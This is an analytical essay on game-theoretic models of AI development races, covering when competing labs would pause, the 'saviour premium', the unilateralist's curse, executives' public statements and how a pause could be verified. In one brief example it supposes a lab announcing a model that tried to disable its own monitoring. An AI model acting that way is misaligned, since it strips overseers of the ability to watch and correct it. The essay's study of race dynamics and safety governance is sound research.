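Tan's cancellation also appears in Abraham and colleagues' table. If the rival accelerates, both of your payoffs include c, so the size of the danger doesn't affect your choice. If the rival goes at the normal pace, your payoff includes c only if you accelerate, so a greater danger gives you more reason not to. Tan considers only a rival that is about to deploy.

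Tan explains the difference by saying that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms are also already racing, and danger can still make them slow down. Whether the rival would create the same danger anyway matters more. Even an enormous shared loss gives a lab no reason to stop if it believes its rival would, though the loss does count in favour of a pause if both labs could pause together.

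Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and dangers in the same way, and they suggest differing perceptions as a subject for later work. Their table can still show what happens when each rival expects to win. Suppose two labs each give themselves a 90% chance of winning at the normal pace. Accelerating can add only 10 percentage points, which is worth at most 8 to them, so a c of 10 is enough to create a coordination game. Overconfidence makes restraint easier in this case, because labs that correctly put their chances at 50% could gain 16 by accelerating and would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

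### How much danger makes a deal possible

The two labs in the earlier bargaining example couldn't agree on how to divide the prize if each gave itself a 70% chance of winning, because racing carried a 30% chance of disaster and pausing still left a 5% chance. For any chance of disaster from racing, d, a deal requires

first lab's odds + second lab's odds ≤ 0.95 / (1 − d).

If each lab thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, a deal becomes possible once d passes about 0.32, so a small amount of evidence of danger could be enough. If each lab were certain that it would win, d would have to pass about 0.53.

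Evidence that a disaster would do more harm also makes a deal easier to reach, because a disaster is much less likely during a joint pause than during a race. In the original example, a disaster left each lab with a payoff of zero. If each lab instead lost more than 6, labs that each put their own chance of winning at 0.7 could make a deal even with d at 0.30. If each lab were certain it would win, the loss to each would have to be more than 90.

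The labs can agree to pause without agreeing about d. Suppose one lab puts the chance that racing ends in disaster at 55% and the other puts it at 10%, while both accept the 5% figure for a pause. If each gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning, the worried lab values racing at 31.5 and the other values it at 63. The total is 94.5, just under the 95 available from a pause, so the worried lab could offer its rival about two thirds of the prize to stop. If the worried lab put d at 40%, it would value racing at 42, and the two labs together would want 105, which is more than a pause could provide.

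Labs could avoid arguing over shares by pausing together and then competing for the whole prize. If the pause didn't change their odds, a lab that gave itself a 70% chance of winning would expect 66.5 from pausing first, compared with 49 from racing now. Each lab could accept the pause and still expect to beat the other. But if one lab thought the pause would help its rival catch up, it would want something in return.

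### Using safer technology to take more risks

Good news about safety can undo some of this caution. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gradually learn more about a technology. At each step, a state can wait, use a cautious version, or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning the race but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states.

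In one example, one state is slightly ahead, and both states consider losing the race 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. The cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it. Both states always use the powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off because the risk is too high. Above about 20%, the leader can hold off too, and if the other state catches up, they both use a cautious version.

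A safety breakthrough that cut the powerful version's risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead states that had been holding off to start using it, with a 16% chance of disaster each time. Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*, which is like driving faster because your car has better brakes. They find it even though they consider only the safest equilibrium available to the states.

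Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety work reduces the danger. Stafford and colleagues also find that safety work starts to reduce the danger sooner when the states are more hostile, because they need less encouragement to use that version. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post about a tool for exploring this trade-off, notes that risk compensation can happen without competition but competition often makes it worse.

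Similarly, raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 in Tan's formula lowers the trigger from 20 to 12.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress favours pacing because careful firms can move faster and so give up less by not racing. The effect of a safety breakthrough may therefore depend on whether it mainly speeds up careful development or makes reckless development less dangerous.

### Not knowing where the danger starts

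In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real labs don't. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published experiments on climate negotiations that studied this uncertainty. Groups usually cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold if they knew where it was, even if they didn't know how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

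In an invented example, ten labs can avoid a disaster by giving up a total of 100 units of speed. Each lab loses 1 point for every unit it gives up, and every lab would lose 30 points in a disaster. If nine labs have given up 10 units each, the tenth can prevent the disaster by giving up 10 as well. It does so because losing 10 points is better than losing 30.

Now suppose the labs know only that the required amount is between 50 and 150 units, with every amount equally likely. A lab that gives up one more unit lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which reduces its own expected loss by only 0.3 units. So no lab gives up anything, and the disaster is certain. Yet if every lab gave up 15 units, each would avoid losing 30.

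A worse disaster would make the labs cooperate again only if each lab lost more than 100 from it. Better research into where the danger starts could also restore cooperation. If it narrowed the possible range from 100 units to less than 30, a lab would gain more from each unit than it gave up for it, even if the labs learned nothing new about how bad the disaster would be.

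## When each developer thinks it is the safer winner

In Tan's basic model, the shared loss from a disaster doesn't affect a developer's decision, because a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys first. But several heads of AI companies think their own company would handle a dangerous system better than its rivals would, which gives them a non-financial reason to win.

### Winning and winning safely

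Each developer's belief that it is the safer winner is about the chance of disaster, d, not the odds of winning, p. A lab could give itself only a 20% chance of winning and still be sure that the world would be better off if it won. Another lab could be confident of winning and think its rivals are just as careful as it is.

A rival that wins the race could lose control of its AI, or it could keep control and use the AI to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count both as catastrophic risks. People who fear an authoritarian government winning mostly worry about the second risk, but Tan's q covers only the first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that anyone who thinks a country morally ought to race must assume that its victory would be much better for the world than its rival's.

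### The saviour premium

Tan extends the basic model by giving a player two safety figures. The player thinks its own system would be safe with probability q-self and its rival's with probability q-rival. Going first then beats letting the rival go first by

(q-self × V) − I + D × (q-self − q-rival).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*, the expected loss that a lab thinks it prevents by deploying before its rival.

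Suppose again that deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each lab 100. A lab puts its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, so the premium is 20. Even with a prize of zero, the lab expects to lose 30 by going first (20 from the chance of disaster and 10 from the deployment cost) and 40 by letting its rival go first, so it deploys. The smallest prize for which it deploys falls from 12.5 to −12.5, so the lab would go first even if success brought it a small loss.

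The table shows the trigger for a lab that puts its own safety at 0.8, calculated from Tan's formula.

| Rival's safety, according to the lab | Trigger if D is 100 | Trigger if D is 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 6.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −12.5 | −37.5 |

If the lab thinks both systems are equally safe, the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision, as before. If it thinks its rival's system is even slightly less safe, a worse disaster makes it deploy sooner. Tan concludes that the players who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to race, provided they also think their rivals' precautions are worse than their own. Tan doesn't discuss the opposite case, shown in the first row, where a lab that thinks its rival is safer holds back more as the possible loss grows.

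As in the basic model, this assumes that the rival is about to deploy. If the rival would wait, a lab with no prize to gain loses 30 by deploying and nothing if it also waits. A lab that fears its rival should therefore strongly favor a joint pause, if it thinks the pause would hold.

The lab could also share its safety methods with its rival. If the prize is 10, the lab expects to lose 22 by going first. If sharing raised the rival's safety to 0.8, the lab would expect to lose only 20 by letting the rival deploy. It would then prefer to go first only if the prize were above 12.5, the same trigger as in the basic model. A lab that could share its methods but doesn't is probably racing at least partly for the prize.

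### When both labs believe it

If lab A thinks it is safer than lab B, and B thinks it is safer than A, at least one of them is wrong, though the other may be right. Tan expects labs that invest different amounts in safety research to end up with systems that differ in safety, and if one system must be deployed, everyone is better off with the safer one. But if both systems are 70% safe, a lab that rushes in for the sake of the world gives up 10 and leaves the chance of disaster at 30%.

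Each lab would like to keep working on safety until just before its rival deploys. Both labs have this plan, so each has a reason to move earlier. Suppose each lab thinks that four years of research would make its own system 80% safe and its rival's 60% safe. Under Tan's formula for safety research, the figures after one year are 33% and 20%. Even with no prize for winning, each lab would rather deploy at that point than see its rival do so, because it expects a 67% chance of disaster from its own system and an 80% chance from its rival's. Either lab could therefore release a system far more dangerous than the one it feared its rival would release three years later.

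Labs also find it harder to reach a deal when each believes it would be the safer winner. In the earlier bargaining example, both labs thought that a race carried a 30% chance of disaster, and they could agree to pause if their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to no more than 1.36. Suppose instead that each puts the chance of disaster at 20% if it wins and 40% if its rival does. A lab collects the prize only when it wins, so only the 20% risk affects its payoff, and racing is now worth 80 times its estimated chance of winning instead of 70 times. The limit drops to about 1.19. Two labs that each gave themselves a 65% chance could make a deal before, but now each wants 52, and only 95 is available to share.

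As before, a worse disaster makes a deal easier, and these two labs could agree again if each one's loss from a disaster were more than about 20. Fear of a disaster makes a lab rush to deploy before its rival, but it can also make the lab more willing to agree that both should stop.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the *unilateralist's curse*. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do more good than harm.

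For example, suppose five research groups have each discovered the same method, which could help both doctors and terrorists. Publishing it would do slightly more harm than good, with a value of −1. The groups make honest estimates of this value: −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.7 and +0.3. The average is exactly right, and four groups keep the method secret, but the group that estimated +0.3 publishes it.

More groups make the mistake more likely. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single group has about a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%, and with ten it is about 82%. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or biased. Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much, given what all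 the other bidders thought the item was worth.

One of the 2016 paper's historical examples is about a race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

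Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone in this position should ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. They calculate that, when good and bad steps are equally common and estimates are quite noisy, each of two people should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. The group with the estimate of +0.3 would then have kept quiet. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, also argues that whether the curse affects people who can act alone depends on how they reason.

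Groups can also agree to decide together. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

### Where the race differs from the curse

Part of the analogy works. In Tan's formula, rating one's own safety higher always lowers the trigger, so if the labs are otherwise alike, the one that rates its own safety highest is ready to deploy first. Suppose five labs are all 70% safe and judge their own safety with unbiased errors of about 10 percentage points. On average, the most confident lab will put its safety at about 82%. The lab that deploys first has therefore probably overestimated its safety, even though the labs as a group haven't.

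The curse also applies to plans that any one member of a group can spoil. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg mention the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Similarly, if a pause needs every lab's consent, the lab with the lowest opinion of it can prevent it.

But Tan stretches the idea a long way. In the original model, the value of the step doesn't depend on who takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because a lab thinks it does. The original actors care only about the common good, while Tan's players also want a prize. The original actors' estimates are also as likely to be too low as too high. Labs that each rate themselves above the others err in their own favour, so averaging their opinions of their own safety wouldn't cancel the errors out.

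Under the curse, the person who acts is the one who sees the least harm in acting, whereas under the saviour premium, the lab in the greatest hurry can be the one most afraid of disaster. The remedy also has to differ. A research group that is about to publish can take its colleagues' silence as a warning. If a lab's rivals are all racing, there is no silence to notice, and the lab would have to take its warning from the fact that its rivals also consider themselves the safest.

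### Developers' reasons in their own words

OpenAI began partly as an alternative to Google. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a message from the company's founding. Its writer doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and so thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The writer wanted the technology to belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. In the quoted lines, the writer is arguing about who should own AI and doesn't claim that OpenAI's engineers would be more careful than Google's.

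In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise limits the saviour premium, since a lab has little reason to race against someone it trusts to be careful. But only OpenAI could decide which rivals qualified, and a lab with a low enough opinion of its rivals would never have to stop.

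The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the newer principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April omit the promise. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's commitment to step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also writes that no lab can ensure a good future alone. His main fear there is that a handful of companies will control superintelligence. On his blog that month, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that nobody should hold, which implies that no developer, including OpenAI, would be a safe winner.

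Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The change makes the company's claim to be a safer winner less explicit, though it doesn't show that OpenAI became less careful.

Anthropic states the belief most directly in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document describes building a technology Anthropic considers dangerous as "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. This argument depends on the assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless, which is the same assumption that makes Tan's players rush.

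Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) repeats the familiar argument that safety researchers need capable models to study. Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. The company admits that this work could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It says it had trained the first version of Claude by spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research before releasing it, and began the release once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

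Tan writes that Elon Musk founded xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" as a correction to OpenAI and Google, which Musk thought were building AI wrongly. Tan treats Musk, Altman and Amodei as three cases of the same belief in superior safety. This oversimplifies, because the argument Tan attributes to Altman is that AGI led by a democratic United States is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Altman could believe this and still think American and Chinese engineers are equally careful.

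Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the same 2023 statement as Altman and Amodei, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. His signature shows that he takes the danger seriously, but not that he thinks a Google victory would be safer than anyone else's.

### Does it help if a careful lab joins?

Amodei defends Anthropic's place in the race by arguing that careful development can succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety in a "race to the top". He says Anthropic has also used its position to argue for regulation, and his second essay proposes principles for AI legislation.

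Amodei can point to a recent example of a rival matching Anthropic's commitment. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees. Altman then said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It is hard to know how much Anthropic influenced this decision, because Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. It will also take time to find out whether OpenAI keeps its promise.

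This defence differs from the saviour premium and conflicts with it, because the more a lab improves its rivals' safety, the less reason it has to beat them. If Anthropic's example raised its rival's safety from 0.6 to 0.7 in Tan's formula, the premium would halve and the trigger would rise from −12.5 to 0.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is running both races at once and encourages its rivals to do the same. He thinks a lab could set an example from second place, and that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company wouldn't push the frontier, and later released models that did. It advises employees to treat Anthropic as a normal racing lab. Dung and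 Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing for self-interest, partly because it can provoke a rival, and think the same case also defeats the moral argument for racing.

The industry's history partly supports the critics. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, several people who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 later founded Anthropic, and Musk presented xAI as a correction to both OpenAI and Google. Each new company had a reason why the existing ones shouldn't win, and each added a competitor to the race.

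A careful lab can make a race safer or more dangerous by joining it, as an invented example shows. Two equal labs are racing, and there is a 40% chance of disaster whichever of them wins. A third lab would carry only a 20% chance. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall danger falls to about 33%. But if the extra competition makes all three labs cut corners, and this adds more than about 7 percentage points to the danger from each, the overall danger rises above the original 40%. If the newcomer also persuades the other two to lower their danger by 5 points each, cutting corners can add up to 10 points per lab before the overall danger exceeds 40%.

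The newcomer's estimate of how much it reduces the danger depends on its estimate of its odds of winning. If it believes it has a 60% chance, it expects to lower the danger by 12 points before counting the effect of competition, when the true figure is about 7. Suppose the added competition raises the danger by 9 points. The newcomer would then think it was making the world safer by 3 points while making it more dangerous by about 2, even if it was right about being the most careful of the three developers.

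## Whether each developer believes its rival would stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In another session, on stage with Dario Amodei, he said a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything within a year or two, but said he wished they had the five to ten years Hassabis estimated.

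When the moderator told Amodei that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work that out. His answer is in the World Economic Forum's transcript, and a second transcript in *Letters #314/315* (Gee, 2026) matches it.

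In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh quote Amodei's doubt about enforcement as if it concerned rival companies. They also credit him with saying that a slower pace would be better for the world, but according to both transcripts, Hassabis said this.

Transformer describes the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. Their remarks fit a coordination game just as well, because neither man said what he would do if his rivals stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study firms that would want to stop if their rivals did, and ask why these firms might still keep going.

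### Where two firms would stop

In their model, two firms start with the same technology and develop it at the same speed. Either can stop at any moment but can never restart, unlike the firms in the same economists' pacing model. As in that model, a firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's until a disaster permanently ends them. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. Here, though, the danger comes only from developing technology more advanced than either firm already has, so it ends when both firms stop.

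A firm whose rival has already stopped only has to compare the gain from continuing with the risk. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3%, it should continue if that month carries a 2% chance of disaster and stop if the chance is 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on how far two competing firms could go by imagining a firm that always wrongly expects its rival to stop right now. They don't claim that real firms think this way. The imagined firm overrates the benefits of continuing because it expects to pull away from a rival that is actually keeping pace, so it stops only when the danger outweighs even these exaggerated benefits. Two firms that see each other's moves instantly and know that they are both rational never go further than this. If one stopped at that point, the other would have nothing to gain by continuing and would stop too, so each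 firm knows that it can end the danger by stopping.

The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. Fudenberg and Koh call this firm a monopolist. They assume that a firm has at least as much to gain from continuing when its rival is closer, so the last firm to stop always gets at least this far.

In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market, and the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and keeps rising. The table uses the figures behind one of the paper's charts, except for the chances of disaster and the whole first row, which are calculated from the paper's formulas and don't appear in it.

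| Stopping point | Time | Hazard rate by then | Chance of disaster before then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best joint stop for the two firms | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Even with perfect information and complete trust, these firms go well past the point where both would prefer to stop. They can't agree to stop together at 1.0, because each would do better by continuing for a while after the other had stopped for good, and the firm that kept the agreement couldn't restart to punish the one that broke it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where one firm has the job of stopping first. With these figures, that firm waits until the upper bound, and its rival stops there too.

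### When a stop takes time to notice

A developer may not learn straight away that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a random delay before the news arrives. The news is always true, but it doesn't reveal when the rival stopped. Silence could mean that the rival is still developing or that it has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet.

During this delay, the rival of a firm that stops first keeps improving its AI and takes some of that firm's profits. The danger also continues, because the rival is still developing AI more advanced than any that exists.

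In the main numerical example, the hazard rate is constant at 1. If a unit of time is a year, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's development lowers them at 0.25. Firms discount future profits at 0.1. (These figures break a condition stated in the paper, that the discount rate must exceed the difference between 0.5 and 0.25, but the results below don't seem to need it.)

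Measured in years of current profit, the formulas give three values:

- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 if one stops and the other never does

A firm that stops first gets somewhere between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices and stops too. It does better than by racing forever only if the rate at which news arrives is above

(discount rate × own gain) / (hazard rate − own gain + loss to rival).

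Here that is 0.05 / 0.75, or 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years. If news takes longer than that on average, neither firm gains by stopping first, so the race can continue forever, though the firms could also stop together.

When news arrives faster than this, the firms always stop eventually, though each would prefer that the other stop first. If news takes about five weeks to arrive on average, stopping second is worth 9.5 and stopping first is worth 8.9. Each firm loses about 7.5 per year while both keep racing, so waiting a month for the other to stop wipes out almost all the advantage of stopping second. Faster news makes this advantage smaller, so one of the firms stops sooner.

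### When the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop after learning that the firm itself had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops. A firm can't tell whether its rival is crazy or rational, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being rational.

With an average delay of two years, the same example gives these results for two firms that are both in fact rational.

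| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| About 9% to 17% | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Above about 17% | Both can stop at once, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows |

A firm with little trust in its rival expects it to keep racing, so it keeps racing too. With medium trust, the firm is willing to stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. With high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, which makes an endless race harder to sustain. If each firm thinks there is an even chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

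Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the odds that the rival is rational, which is the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it isn't. In the example, if the odds are below about 0.049, a probability of a little under 5%, detection can't help, however fast it is.

These levels of trust are so low that a firm more than 80% sure its rival will never stop may still be willing to stop first. Racing is worth so little in this example that the firm has hardly anything to lose by stopping. Stopping won't save the firm if its rival never does, because in this example such a rival eventually causes a disaster.

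The next table shows what happens when only the hazard rate changes. These figures also come from the paper's formulas.

| Hazard rate | Longest average delay that rules out an endless race between rational firms | Least trust that can ever be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 7 years | 13% |
| 0.8 | 11 years | 7% |
| 1 | 15 years | 5% |
| 2 | 35 years | 1% |

Firms need more trust and faster news to stop when the technology is less dangerous, because racing is then more attractive. If the hazard rate fell below 0.5, a firm's own gain from development would outweigh the danger, and it would continue even if its rival had stopped.

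### Why faster news can get in the way

Faster news doesn't always help two firms stop, because it also means a firm gives up less by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If one of the bakers from earlier can see the other's shop from her window, she loses little by opening for one more Sunday to check that it is closed, but she would give up many free Sundays if the news took months to reach her. When AI firms keep racing to check on each other, the danger continues while they wait.

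Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational (odds of 0.09). The table gives the value of each choice, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop now | Wait for news that it has stopped | Stop first, expecting a rational rival to wait for news | Race forever against a rival that never goes first |
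| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 15 months | 1.51 | 1.61 | 1.03 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, a firm that expects its rival to stop now should stop too, because stopping together is worth 1.51 and waiting is worth 1.42. With a 15-month delay, waiting is worth 1.61, so each firm waits for the other to stop and they don't stop together. Stopping first is worth only 1.03, which is less than racing forever, so neither firm does that either, and they race forever. With a six-month delay, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever.

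As detection gets faster, coordination breaks down when the average delay falls to about 28 months and returns when it falls to a little under seven months. These delays correspond to detection rates of about 0.43 and 1.79 in the paper. A regulator that shortened the delay from four years to one would therefore make matters worse for these two firms, unless it also raised their trust.

When coordination returns, the firms can no longer rely on stopping together, so one has to stop first. The improvement may also be small at first. Fudenberg and Koh guarantee only that, with a six-month delay, two rational firms will race forever no more than about 90% of the time. In other equilibria, one firm reliably stops first and its rival follows.

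### What the model leaves out

Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the upper bound also works with more than two firms, but they analyse delay and trust only for two. More rivals would probably make trust harder, because in this model the danger continues if even one firm keeps making new advances. If a developer has four rivals, and each is independently 80% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are willing is only 41%.

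Both firms also know the hazard rate. If one firm thought the rate in the main example was 0.4 instead of 1, it would see more profit than danger in continuing, whatever its rival did, and the rival could not tell it apart from a crazy type. A real developer that wonders whether its rival would stop therefore has to consider how likely the rival thinks disaster is, as well as whether the rival keeps its promises.

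The news in the model is always true. A real developer could announce that it had stopped and carry on in secret, so a rival would have to wait for the announcement and then judge whether it was true.

The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops. A firm then faces the existing danger whether or not it stops, so it weighs the gain from continuing against how fast the danger is growing.

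For example, suppose firms discount the future at 10% a year and development adds 0.08 a year to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is already 0.2, a firm whose profits would grow by 20% a year should stop. If the rate is 0.5, the same firm should continue, because it has less expected future profit to lose. More evidence of danger could then prolong the race, the opposite of its effect in the main model.

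In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can never restart. They expect that if firms could restart, the threat of resuming might help them stop earlier, but could also keep them racing past the upper bound. Real developers can restart, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did after pauses in 2026.

### If a firm thinks it is winning

In *Racing to Ruin*, the two firms are always level until one stops, and both know it, so the paper doesn't cover rivals that disagree about who is ahead. The calculations below are inferences that apply the paper's formulas to such cases. They show that the result depends on what a confident firm believes.

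As in the pacing model, a firm that thinks it has a lead may be more willing to stop. Suppose it believes it is a year ahead. If it stops, its rival spends the next year covering ground the leader has already found to be safe, so there is no danger during that year. With the figures from the main example, stopping is worth about 1.37 to the leader even if the rival never stops, compared with 1.18 for racing forever. A lead of about eight months is enough to make stopping better. Two firms that each believed they were a year ahead would both stop.

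This assumes that the ground the leader has already covered is equally safe for both developers. A leader that believes it is more careful than its rival would expect the rival to cause disasters that the leader had avoided, so being ahead would give it less reason to stop.

A firm may instead believe that it will pull away from its rival. Suppose it thinks that its own development will raise its profits at a rate of 0.8 a year instead of 0.5. This lowers the longest average delay at which it would stop first from 15 years to under six, and raises the least trust it needs from about 5% to about 12%. If it thought the rate was above 1, it would never stop. A rival that hears a developer predict enormous gains from its next models also has good reason to doubt that the developer would stop.

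Each firm may also expect the other to give up first. With the five-week delay from earlier, a firm should keep racing if it is sure that its rival will stop within about five weeks. If both firms are sure of this, both keep racing. After five weeks, each might conclude that it was wrong, or that its rival will surely give up next month. In the second case the race continues, even though both firms want it to end and neither is irrational.

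In the Davos session, Hassabis said he had always been very confident that Google would return to the top of the AI rankings, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Amodei expected companies led by researchers to succeed, and he counted both Anthropic and Google among them. Both men were confident in their own companies but also wanted more time. Neither remark shows whether they expected one company to gain a large lead over the other.

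### What a developer could check today

If developers agreed to pause, each would need a way to check whether the others had stopped. At a meeting in Paris in 2025, Hassabis called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor AI projects, according to Gee's transcript. In July 2026, he proposed that developers share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch, and that the leading labs coordinate a slowdown if major risks were discovered, according to Semafor.

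Checking models before launch would reveal little about whether a lab had paused development. If a lab normally submitted a model every four months, its rivals would learn almost nothing from a four-month gap. The lab could also train a more powerful model and use it internally without submitting it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the standards body would provide news about products, not the news about development that a rival would need when deciding whether to stop.

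Watching data centres from outside has a similar weakness. Heavy power use suggests that the chips are busy, but a lab that has stopped training new models still needs many chips to serve its customers. Shutting down a whole site would be much clearer evidence, but few developers would agree to a pause that also ended their existing business. Evaluators working inside a lab, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could see more, as long as the lab showed them all its training runs.

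In a July 2026 statement, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause.

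## What developers reveal about their progress and their problems

A developer can learn something about a rival by watching its data centres, but the rival chooses how much to reveal about what its new models can do and what has gone wrong with them. The same announcement can slow a race down or speed it up.

### Progress, danger and safety methods

When a lab announces progress, such as an unreleased model that can do a month of engineering work unaided, a rival far behind may give up on coming first, or it may gamble by skipping safety tests because it has little to lose. Either way, the rival learns that such a model is possible, which helps if it was about to abandon the same approach.

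If a lab announces a danger, such as a model that tried to disable its own monitoring, a rival may check its own models and slow down. The rival may also suspect a trick, since the lab would benefit if the rival slowed down.

In Tan's formula, sharing *safety methods* gives a lab less reason to beat its rival. But the rival may use the methods to release a more powerful model sooner, which is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

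The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. Many AI researchers published their methods freely at the time, and he thought the short-term effects of more openness were mostly good. He also favoured openness about safety measures and goals in the long run. He worried more about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. A developer with a small lead might then lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed it down.

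### Why silence should give bad news away

In theory, labs can't hide bad results by saying nothing. Suppose every lab has a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and can prove its score to customers. If customers assume a silent lab has the average score of 50, every lab above 50 will publish. The silent labs now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981.

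Labs with low scores stay silent if publishing proof of their scores does them enough harm. If the harm is as bad as losing 10 points, for example, labs that score below 20 stay silent. Those labs average 10, so a lab that scores 20 would gain only 10 points by publishing, which just offsets the harm. Part of the harm may be that the proof helps a rival, for example by revealing how the lab trained its model.

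A lab's silence also looks less suspicious if some labs haven't run the test. If half haven't run it and customers can't tell which, labs that scored below about 41 can stay silent and be mistaken for labs that haven't. If nobody can check the scores, every lab can claim 95, and customers learn nothing from the claims.

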